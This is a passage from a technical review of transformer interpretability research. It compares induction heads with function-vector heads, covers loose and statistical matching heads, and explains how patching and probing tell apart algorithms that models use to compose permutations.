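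Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector (FV) heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find FV heads, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task $t$. Call this average $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with $\bar a^t$. The head's FV score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer,

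$$S_{FV}(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a^t) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}),$$

averaged over prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt.

The function vector for a task is the sum of $\bar a^t$ over the heads with the highest FV scores. When Yin and Steinhardt added this sum to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers, most models, though not Pythia-2.8B, recovered most of the accuracy they had lost from the shuffling. Unlike ablation, which tests whether a model needs certain heads, this experiment tests whether their output is enough to restore accuracy.

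Induction heads and FV heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly for FV. Ablating many induction heads will therefore probably remove some FV heads too.

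Yin and Steinhardt first used mean ablation to remove the 1 to 20% of heads that ranked highest on each score, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results, but removing FV heads lowered it the most.

They then repeated the test without the overlap. When removing induction heads, they kept the top 2% of FV heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still greatly reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, removing either type had a similar effect.

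This is good evidence that larger models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads, but weaker evidence that they do not use induction, because the experiment did not switch off any head that does both jobs.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the FV mechanism. The heads might instead do both jobs throughout and get lower induction scores as their attention becomes more varied, but that would not easily explain why removing FV heads without high induction scores does so much damage.

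### Training a model not to copy

If models must learn induction before they can learn other few-shot tasks, a model with little reason to copy should struggle to learn those tasks. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests this with a training method called Hapax, which ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the text. In A B C A B D, it ignores the loss on the second B, because A B occurred earlier, but counts the loss on the second A and the D.

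The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one with the ordinary loss and one with Hapax, which ignored 31.7% of the tokens. They also trained a control that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for Hapax. The drop therefore came from which tokens Hapax ignored rather than how many. The Hapax model also formed fewer and weaker induction heads.

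Its accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals, was still close to the ordinary model's. The table shows average accuracy at the end of training, with five examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen normally | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None with the same answer as the query | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. Excluding such examples lowered the ordinary model's average accuracy on three tasks about whole sentences from 39.2% to 4.7%. Much of its apparent success seems to have come from repeating labels in the prompt.

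The Hapax model's lead in the second row may overstate its ability. Its training counted a token only if that token had not followed the same preceding token before, which encouraged the model to avoid earlier answers. This helps when the right answer is always new. The safer conclusion is that strong copying is not necessary for learning these tasks. Even this conclusion is limited, because the Hapax model still copied to some extent. At the end of training, its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. A stricter version that also ignored near-repeats reduced copying by 89%. Among tasks with a clear difference, it did worse than the ordinary model on most when the examples were chosen normally, but better on most when the examples excluded the answer.

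FV heads still developed in the Hapax model and mattered for its abstractive tasks. Strong induction therefore does not seem necessary for FV heads to form, though it remains unclear what their early induction scores mean.

A model can also copy well with few induction heads if it has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a dedicated copying component. These models formed four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but repeated random sequences more accurately.

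### Which results conflict

The results on falling loss and few-shot accuracy are mostly compatible. In models with more than 345 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads affected the loss gap more than removing FV heads did, while removing FV heads affected few-shot accuracy more. The Hapax study also links the loss gap to copying. In the ordinary model, the gap grew suddenly during training, but not when the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict.

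These findings support Olsson and colleagues' claim in the sense they intended and provide some of the causal evidence that was missing for larger models. They don't establish that induction heads account for most of the effect in those models. Yin and Steinhardt found that the difference between the two types of head shrank as models grew, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. "Medium" still seems a fair grade for the claim about falling loss in large models, but the claim looks wrong for few-shot learning in general.

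The results for small models conflict more directly. Below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either type of head affected the loss gap no more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues found large effects from induction heads in small models. Unlike Olsson and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation, let later attention patterns change and spared heads that scored highly on both measures. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, but no experiment here tests them separately.

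Crosbie and Shutova's results are compatible with the Hapax study, because a model trained without much copying can learn another method for a task that ordinary models solve by induction. But they seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that large models lose little few-shot accuracy without induction heads. Overlap between induction heads and FV heads may be part of the explanation, since Crosbie and Shutova did not spare FV heads. The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the answer is one of a few labels that the examples normally contain, so copying the right label is enough. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from a collection in which the model often has to supply the answer from its own knowledge. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" tests on Llama-3-8B with its induction heads removed but its FV heads kept would show which explanation matters more.

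## Recognising inexact and statistical matching

Most of the ablations described so far selected heads by how well they match identical tokens. Some heads make looser matches, such as between two words with the same meaning or two contexts that share only some of their tokens. A model may therefore still retrieve material from its context after an investigator has removed every head with a high prefix-matching score.

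### Matching by sound, language or position

Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages or match a word with its antonym. Others match "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

Their most detailed example is a head they observed on a poem. At the word "gleam", the head attended strongly to the line break after "dream". The poem had no earlier "gleam", so this could not be exact induction. The head also did ordinary induction in the poem. At the end of a repeated "I'm", it attended to the token after the earlier "I'm".

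To find out what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues broke its inputs down into features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable property, and they used a separately trained network that supplies 10 million of them. Suppose the vector at the query position is roughly $\sum_f a_f d_f$ and the vector at the attended position is roughly $\sum_g b_g d_g$, where the $d$'s are feature directions and $a_f$ and $b_g$ say how active each feature is. Leaving out the scaling, the attention score is then

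$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g \; d_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_g,$$

so each pair of features contributes one term. In a literal induction head, the largest terms would pair "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X". In the poetry head, the top pair was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound.

The same method works for the OV circuit, where the top pair was "the current token is a line break" and "predict a line break", as in a literal induction head. Luger and colleagues conclude that the inexact matching is entirely in the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and that the head then copies as usual.

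Researchers might find heads that match inexactly by looking for a low prefix-matching score and a high copying score. A head with these scores may be matching something other than tokens, and its attention on ordinary text may show what it matches. However, the conclusion about the QK circuit comes from a close look at one head, so other heads that match inexactly may work differently. The conclusion also relies on features, which only approximate a model's activations.

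Another head in the same model matches on something still more abstract. Earlier work found that it selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but on a broad sample of text it seems to help the model repeat currently relevant content. Its keys respond to features for relevant content, and its queries respond to features indicating that the model is about to produce such content. The features differ between multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The OV circuit again copies the attended content. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

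### Separate heads for tokens and words

Many words consist of several tokens, so a model can repeat a word either one token at a time or as a unit. Feucht and colleagues argue that language models do both. They call this the dual-route model, after a theory of human reading in which one route turns letters into sounds and the other goes directly to the word's meaning. In one case they cite, a patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot", apparently because only the second route still worked.

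To find heads that copy whole words, they wrote prompts in which a list of random tokens is followed by a word such as "waxwing", which has the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then appear again, followed by "w". They recorded each head's output at the position just before this second "w" and inserted it into a run whose first half contained different tokens, so that there was nothing to copy. This procedure is called activation patching. A head's concept-copying score is the resulting change in the probability of "ax",

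$$S_{\text{concept}} = P(\text{ax} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{ax} \mid \text{not patched}),$$

averaged over many words. The model predicts "ax" one position later than the patch. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" and have little effect on "ax", so a high score suggests that the head carries the whole word. A token-copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the probability of the very next one.

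The two scores identify mostly different heads, which attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which has the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window". The concept heads attend to "ane", since models tend to store the meaning of a word at its last token. A prefix-matching score would count only the attention to "window".

Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated each group. Each prompt listed ten words, then a second list, such as their translations, with the last entry missing. The results below are for Llama 2 7B.

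| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Repeating English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

A model can still repeat English words after either ablation because one route is enough. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 3 8B repeated a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression, keeping what the code did but not its wording.

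The separation is weaker for single-token words and unclear in Pythia-6.9B, where removing token heads also damaged translation. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other three models, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two types of head may not have fully separated.

In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama 2 7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in several languages. Besides attending inexactly, these heads copy something more abstract than a token.

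Patching FV heads, which carry a summary of the task, had the opposite effect and changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. But the two groups of heads overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest FV score. Some of the damage that Yin and Steinhardt found when they removed FV heads may therefore come from losing the ability to copy meanings.

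### Longer matches and counting

Heads that match exact tokens also differ in how many they match. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small. One is a standard induction head, which needs only a single matching token. The other is a long-prefix head, which responds mainly when at least two tokens match. The researchers altered passages with long matches so that only one token still matched. The long-prefix head's average attention to the right token fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while the standard head's stayed at about 0.45.

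A head can combine several matches. If $N$ earlier positions match equally well and no others match, the softmax gives each a weight of $1/N$. The head's output then contains each token in proportion to how often it followed a match. This is a bigram estimate if the match is one token long and a trigram estimate if it is two tokens long.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, showed that small transformers learn to do this. They generated each training sequence from a new Markov chain with two or three states, so the transition probabilities had to come from the sequence itself. When all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for moving from state $a$ to state $b$ is

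$$\frac{c_{ab} + 1}{N_a + K},$$

where $c_{ab}$ is the number of such moves so far, $N_a$ is the number of moves out of $a$, and $K$ is the number of states. If a two-state chain has gone from 0 to 1 three times out of three, the estimate is 4/5. Two-layer attention-only models came close to this optimum. Early in training they used only the overall frequency of each state, and they later switched quickly to counting pairs.

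Transformers with three heads per layer also learned to use the last two tokens, while those with one head per layer did no better than bigrams. One likely reason is that matching two tokens requires the model to bring two earlier tokens to each position, which is hard for a single first-layer head.

*In-Context Language Learning* bears on the difference between copying and composition. It trained models on text from randomly generated automata, machines that move to a new state with each symbol. Working out the current state means composing the effects of all the symbols so far. The head that matched the last two tokens did not seem to favour positions where the automaton had been in the same state.

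A 12-layer model's predictions also resembled predictions based on counting. The study compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The model's average distance was 0.21 from a trigram model with smoothing and 0.36 from the automaton's true probabilities. It was closest, at 0.16, to a small network that was given only the frequencies of tokens overall, after earlier occurrences of the last token, and after earlier occurrences of the last two tokens.

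This is fairly good evidence that matching accounts for much of what these transformers predict, but it does not rule out some state tracking. A separate test used a model's activations to predict whether two positions shared a state, and it was more accurate for transformers than for other architectures. But a model could get this information from matching alone, because the most recent symbols may reveal a good deal about the state.

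The researchers also gave a 340-million-parameter language model heads with fixed attention to matches of one, two and three tokens. Its perplexity on ordinary text fell from 16.96 to 15.82, so this kind of matching is useful outside artificial languages too.

### Weighting partial matches

Exact counting works badly when matches are rare. If the last two tokens have occurred together only once before, the count gives probability 1 to whatever came next and 0 to everything else. The loss is infinite if one of the other tokens then appears. Older statistical language models smoothed their counts to avoid this. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo et al.) shows that an induction circuit can do something similar.

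Suppose the circuit compares the last $k$ tokens. The first layer has $k$ heads, and head $r$ copies the token from $r$ places back, so each position $i$ carries the $k$ tokens before it. The second-layer head compares these with the last $k$ tokens of the sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. It gives position $i$ the score

$$a_i = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,[x_{i-r} = x_{n-r+1}],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise. Each $\beta_r$ says how much a match at that place counts. The softmax exponentiates these scores, and the head copies the tokens it attends to, so token $m$ gets the probability

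$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,x_i = m} e^{a_i}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}},$$

where $i$ runs from $k+1$ to $n$. (The model in this derivation reads the average directly as a probability, without a final softmax.) If all the $\beta_r$ equal $\beta$, each further matching token multiplies a position's weight by $e^{\beta}$.

When $k = 2$ and the sequence is 0 1 1 0 0 0 1, the circuit compares the last two tokens, 0 1, with the two tokens before each of five positions.

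| Position | Two tokens before it | Tokens that match 0 1 | Weight | Weight at $\beta = 2$ | Token at the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 1 | both | $e^{2\beta}$ | 54.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 | second | $e^{\beta}$ | 7.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 | neither | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 0 | first | $e^{\beta}$ | 7.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 0 | first | $e^{\beta}$ | 7.4 | 1 |

At $\beta = 2$, the positions that hold a 1 have a total weight of 62.0 out of 77.8, so the predicted probability of 1 is 0.80. At $\beta = 0$, every position counts equally and the probability is 2/5. It rises to 0.61 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.96 at $\beta = 4$, and approaches 1, the answer from exact counting, as $\beta$ grows.

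We can also write the estimate as a mixture of counts. Let $\gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$. A position with $j$ matching tokens has weight $(1+\gamma)^j$, and expanding this power gives one term for every subset of the matching tokens. In the example, the total weight is

$$5 + (2+3)\gamma + \gamma^2.$$

The 5 is the total number of positions. The 2 is the number that match in the second token, and the 3 is the number that match in the first. The last term comes from the one position that matches in both. At $\beta = 2$, these three terms make up 6%, 41% and 52% of the total. If the pair 0 1 had never occurred before, the last term would be zero and the prediction would depend on the shorter matches. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a classical method, also mixes estimates from contexts of different lengths, but its mixing weights don't adjust to each sequence in this way.

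A start token provides a second kind of smoothing. Suppose it always gets the score $\kappa$ and its value is spread evenly over the vocabulary $V$. This adds $e^{\kappa}/|V|$ to the numerator for every token and $e^{\kappa}$ to the denominator, as if each token had already occurred a fixed number of times. If we set $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha |V|)$ and let $\beta$ grow, only exact matches and the start token keep any weight, and the estimate becomes

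$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|},$$

where $N$ is the number of exact matches and $N(m)$ is the number that $m$ followed. With $\alpha = 1$, the example gives (1+1)/(1+2), or 0.67. This has the same form as the optimal estimate for Edelman and colleagues' task. Using the same $\kappa$ but keeping $\beta$ at 2 combines both kinds of smoothing and gives 0.62.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences with a five-token vocabulary, in which each token depended on the previous two. Without a start token, the models spread their attention over partial matches. With a start token, they attended to exact matches and the start token when different contexts had unrelated next-token probabilities. When contexts that ended in the same token had similar probabilities, the models used partial matches even with a start token.

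In that last case they also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the one before it. Changing these weights in the example from 2 and 2 to 3 and 1 lowers the probability of 1 from 0.80 to 0.71, because position 4 now counts for more. Standard transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation showed the same attention patterns, and a hand-built circuit with only these two weights to train predicted about as well as they did.

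### Partial matches in ordinary text

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) provides some evidence for this weighting in a larger model. Oskin measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on four novels. For each position that followed an earlier match, Oskin divided the head's attention by its average at the same distance, so a value of 1 means no preference.

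| Heads | One token matches | Two tokens | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by their attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |

If the weighting is exponential, the logarithm of the ratio between the first two columns gives a rough estimate of $\beta$ for the second token, about 0.8 for all heads together and 2.1 for the single head. Oskin sees the same exponential rule here as in D'Angelo and colleagues' small models, but a constant $\beta$ would require a similar increase from two tokens to three, and there is little or no increase. A circuit that compares only the last two tokens would produce this pattern, as would a head that already gives most of its attention to two-token matches, because that attention can't rise much further.

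This kind of matching takes up only a small part of the model's attention. Excluding attention sinks such as the first token, Oskin found that 1.7% of attention went to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction may matter more than this figure suggests, because the amount of attention does not measure its effect on the prediction.

The length of the match also does not fully explain which earlier occurrence a head uses. Oskin selected 16 heads that often find an earlier copy of the current token and tested a rule that predicts whatever followed the copy they attend to most. A rule based on the longest matching phrase selected the same copy about half the time. In one case, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach", based on an earlier "to tell the coach" in the same scene.

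The rule based on the heads improved a simple forecaster's agreement with Mistral-7B by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with at most 0.96 for rules based on the text alone. The heads therefore seem to use the content of the passage to choose between occurrences. Oskin did not remove any heads, so the result shows only that their attention is informative.

Matching by meaning may also depend on distance. Oskin hid a fact in a long document and asked about it using either the same key word or a description that shared no content words with the fact. When the fact was about 1,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered at least 90% of the questions that used a description. At 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, they answered at most 16% of them. When the question used the exact word, Mistral-7B still answered about 90% at 32,000 tokens, as did Llama-3.1-70B at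 128,000. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. Investigators testing for matching by meaning should still vary the distance, because a model that fails at long distances may still have the mechanism.

### Choosing a position from accumulated evidence

The circuits described so far find a position by comparing it with the current context. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a circuit that uses evidence from the whole sequence to choose how far back to look. In the paper's task, each token within a sequence depends on the token a fixed number of places earlier. This lag varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it. The transition probabilities are the same in every sequence, so the model can learn them in training.

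Three layers are enough for this:

1. The first layer checks how well each possible lag explains each token, using the learned transition probabilities.
2. The second layer collects these results from earlier positions.
3. The third layer attends to the token at the best-supported lag.

Let $\bar p_\ell$ be the average support for lag $\ell$, normalised at each step so that the support for all the lags adds up to 1. The attention to the token at that lag is

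$$w_\ell = \frac{e^{\beta \bar p_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{\beta \bar p_{\ell'}}}.$$

If lags 1, 2 and 3 have average support of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 and $\beta = 10$, the weights are 0.16, 0.74 and 0.10. Trained models used a larger $\beta$ and attended almost entirely to one position. Two-layer models could not solve the task with any number of heads tested. In trained three-layer models, the attention in the first and third layers nearly matched that of a hand-built version, while the second layer differed somewhat.

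D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion call this a generalisation of the induction head. The third layer copies a token from the context, as an induction head does, but the output matrix then applies the learned transition probabilities to it, so the model predicts what usually follows that token at the chosen lag. The predicted token may not have appeared in the sequence. A test on repeated random tokens could miss this circuit too, because the circuit doesn't detect repeats.

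Language models must make a similar choice when a word such as "the" or "New" has had several continuations in the same text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) links this choice to induction heads whose attention adapts to the context. Qwen2.5 models were tested on predicting artificial sequences after all their induction heads were zero-ablated. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped greatly but stayed above chance in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The models needed their induction heads for this task, but the ablation alone does not show how those heads affect the choice between continuations.

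### Whether a loose match is still copying

The copying rule requires an earlier token to equal the current one. A loose head uses another relation instead, such as "rhymes with" or "means the same as", but still retrieves something from the matching position. If no earlier token has that relation to the current one, the head has nothing to retrieve. It therefore seems reasonable to call this copying, with a broader definition of a match.

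The wider definition changes how to interpret two of the earlier tests. Exact copying still works if we consistently rename the tokens in a prompt, but a head that matches rhymes will generally fail if we replace "dream" and "gleam" with words that do not rhyme. A model that fails on a renamed prompt may therefore still be copying. A model may also be copying when its answer does not appear in the prompt, because a model that translates a word with its concept heads retrieves the meaning from the prompt but may output a word that is not there.

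The definition could be stretched until it covers everything. With addition mod 5 again, the prompt might be "1+1=2, 2+4=1, 3+4=". A head that treats sums with the same total as matching would attend to the first answer, because 1+1 and 3+4 both make 2, and correctly copy 2. But before the head can copy the answer, the model must work out that the totals are equal, which takes addition or something equivalent to it.

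Changing the first fact to "1+2=3" distinguishes this head from a model that computes the answer directly. No earlier sum now equals 2, so the head has nothing to copy, but the composition rule still gives 2. If the model gets the first prompt right and the second wrong, the investigator should look at the layers before the head to see how the model compares the totals.

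## Testing whether a model composes a long sequence of operations

Addition mod 5 has only 25 sums, so a model can answer all of them from a stored table. Long sequences of operations are too numerous to store this way. For example, there are more than $10^{77}$ sequences of 100 permutations of three objects, so a model that gives the right final order for a new sequence must be combining the permutations somehow. Researchers can then examine the model's internal computation to find out how.

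Li and colleagues studied this task with permutations from $S_3$ and $S_5$, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The model reads one permutation at a time and, after each one, outputs the product so far, which they call the state. They chose the task because many other tasks, such as simulating a finite automaton, can be rewritten as tracking five objects.

Copying helps little here. The input contains permutations but no states, so a head that finds a match has no earlier state to copy. Even if the input included the states, the copied state would usually be wrong. If the same block of permutations, with product $b$, occurs once after state $u$ and again after state $v$, the resulting states are $ub$ and $vb$. Because $b$ has an inverse, these are equal only if $u = v$. With random permutations that happens about one time in six for $S_3$ and one in 120 for $S_5$, however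 long the matching block is.

### Four ways to compute the product

A sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer, so 100 permutations take 99 layers. A parallel algorithm uses a fixed number of layers for a sequence of any length. Such an algorithm exists for $S_3$, but probably not for $S_5$. A later section explains why.

The associative algorithm does one round of the pairwise multiplication from the background section in each layer. Take the sequence 213, 132, 231, 213, 321, 132, 213, 321, in the notation used there. The model stores each product at the last position of its block:

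| | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 132 | 213 | 132 | 321 |
| After layer 1 | 312 | 132 | 231 | 231 |
| After layer 2 | | 213 | | 312 |
| After layer 3 | | | | 132 |

After layer 1, for example, position 4 holds the product of the third and fourth permutations. After layer 2 it holds the product of the first four. Three layers are therefore enough for eight permutations, and seven are enough for 100. (The table leaves out entries that the final answer does not need. The other positions do the same thing at the same time to get their own running products.)

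The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the product, then finds the rest of the answer by the associative method. We can build any permutation from swaps of two objects. For a given permutation, the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, and this is called its parity. A product is odd if it contains an odd number of odd permutations. The example contains seven odd permutations, so the answer must be 132, 213 or 321. Order doesn't matter for this count, so a model can find the parity in a few layers, whatever the length of the sequence.

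### The signature of each algorithm

Li and colleagues distinguished these algorithms with a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They took a sequence and made a corrupted copy in which only the first permutation was different. They ran the model on the corrupted copy but, after a chosen layer, replaced the activations at the first $p$ positions with those from the original run. They measured how far this restored the original answer with

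$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where LD is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Changing the first permutation in the example from 213 to 321 changes the final answer from 132 to 213. After layer 2, position 4 now holds 321 instead of 213. Patching positions 1 to 3 after this layer does not change the answer, because the final position will read only position 4. Patching positions 1 to 4 restores 213 at position 4, and the last layer again gives 132.

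The shortest prefix that restores the answer therefore depends on the algorithm. For eight permutations it is:

| Algorithm | At the input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel, finishing in layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The parity-associative algorithm gives the associative pattern when the original and corrupted answers have the same parity. When their parities differ, patching a partial prefix no longer restores the full answer once the model has computed the parity. It restores everything except the parity, which stays wrong at the final position. When the two cases are averaged, there is a middle region where patching restores the answer about halfway.

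The other test uses a probe, a linear classifier trained to read the state or its parity from the activations at one position. Under the associative algorithm, the maximum sequence length at which a probe can read the state should double with each layer, from 32 after five layers to 64 after six and 128 after seven. Under the sequential algorithm, this maximum should increase by one per layer. Under the parallel algorithm, a probe should be able to read the state at any length after a fixed number of layers. Under the parity-associative algorithm, a probe should be able to read the parity at every length in early layers, but the maximum length for the full state should still double with each layer.

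### What models learn when trained on the task

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each group and kept 10% for analysis. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, to output the correct state at every position. They also trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of other sizes, starting some from pretrained weights and others from random weights.

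Every model analysed in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative signature, and patching and probing always indicated the same one. Sometimes two training runs that differed only in the order of the data produced different mechanisms. No model showed signs of the sequential algorithm, as expected from the number of layers. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so it could compose only 13 permutations at one per layer, but the models were accurate on sequences about as long as those in training.

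The attention patterns also fit these two mechanisms. In associative models, the strongest links formed a rough tree that joined positions further apart with each layer. Parity-associative models had "parity heads" in their early layers, which attended mainly to odd permutations. The clearest parity head for $S_3$ attended significantly more to odd than to even permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative $S_3$ model, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

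The mechanism affects how well a model handles longer sequences. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about the training length and then fell steeply. Associative models generally remained accurate for longer, and they began to get the state and its parity wrong at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the state wrong. They also learned the parity at all 100 positions before they learned the full state.

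Architecture and starting weights influenced the choice of mechanism much more than model size did. Li and colleagues could also change it by giving the model another task first:

| Model and earlier training | Mechanism learned on $S_3$ |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or not | Roughly half of each |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, random weights | Mostly parity-associative |
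| Random weights, then artificial documents with topics | Associative |
| Random weights or pretrained Pythia, then predicting parity | Parity-associative |

The artificial documents used the six permutations as words, with some words more common in each topic. Documents made of random permutations did not change the proportions. The classifications in these comparisons are less certain than the earlier ones because they rely on accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps rather than on patching or probes.

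### Matching a signature is not proof

Li and colleagues describe the signatures as necessary but not sufficient. A model that uses the associative algorithm must show the associative pattern, but another mechanism could produce the same pattern. Prefix patching shows where information about the first permutation is at each layer, but not whether position 4 holds the product of four permutations or some other summary of them. The parity-associative models may be an example, since Li and colleagues suspect that these models combine the non-parity part by a brittle method based on heuristics or memorisation.

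A stricter test would swap intermediate results. The blocks "213, 132" and "321, 213" have the same product, 312. If a model stores products, replacing the activations for one block with those for the other should leave the final answer unchanged. Replacing them with activations for a block whose product is 231 should change the answer to the one obtained with 231 in place of 312.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, did a similar experiment on recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from step to step. At a stage of training when the networks tracked only part of the state, the researchers moved the components encoding that part from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 steps, at least 90% of the predictions matched the transferred state, correctly updated by the new sequence's inputs. This is much stronger evidence of composition than a probe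 provides, because the networks continued to compute with the transferred state.

### How an induction circuit would look

An induction circuit gives a different pattern because its answer depends on one matched position. Take the eight tokens P Q A B R S T A, and suppose that layer 1 contains the previous-token head and layer 2 the induction head. The circuit predicts B. The table gives the shortest prefix that would restore this answer after each change:

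| Token changed | At the input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the copied token | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The first A, the matched token | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| P, Q, R, S or T | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Changing any one of the eight permutations in the earlier example would change the product, because every element of a group has an inverse. In an induction task, most changes to the sequence have little effect on the prediction unless they create another match. Induction also needs no more layers if we insert 100 unrelated tokens between the two A's, while the associative algorithm needs another layer each time the sequence doubles in length.

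A parallel algorithm could be mistaken for induction because both move information to the final position after a fixed number of layers. Corrupting each position in turn, not just the first, can help distinguish them. If the answer depends on every position, the model isn't copying from a single match.

### When a model tracks only part of the state

A model can do better than chance without composing the operations in order. Zhang and Li trained small transformers from random weights on many groups, again with sequences of 100 elements. One group was $A_4$, the 12 even permutations of four objects. These fall into three classes of four, which combine like numbers added mod 3. From the 17th position onwards, the model predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the right permutation only 24.98% of the time. It had apparently learned the class and was guessing among its four members.

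This gives a simple prediction:

$$\text{exact accuracy} \approx \frac{\text{accuracy on the class}}{\text{size of the class}}.$$

For the 24 permutations of four objects, the classes are odd and even, with 12 members each. If the model always gets the parity right, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 8.3%, twice the chance rate. Zhang and Li observed this accuracy.

These classes contain exactly the information that remains when we ignore the order of the inputs. Zhang and Li prove that no model that ignores order can reliably recover more, and that for random inputs from a finite group, such a model's best accuracy approaches one divided by the class size as the sequence gets longer. When they shuffled the earlier inputs, the transformers' predictions hardly changed beyond the first few positions. Shuffling is easy to add to patching and probing, and a model that composes non-commuting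 operations should usually change its answer when the inputs are shuffled.

In a separate set of 21 runs, five transformers learned to track finer classes, and one of them tracked six classes that depend on the order of the inputs.

These results seem at odds with the near-perfect tracking that Li and colleagues found. Depth may partly explain the difference, because Zhang and Li's main transformers had four layers, which can combine only 16 permutations if each layer combines them in pairs. But depth can't fully explain it, because a model they trained for five million updates on permutations of four objects tracked the exact state for only nine steps.

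### Pretrained models without extra training

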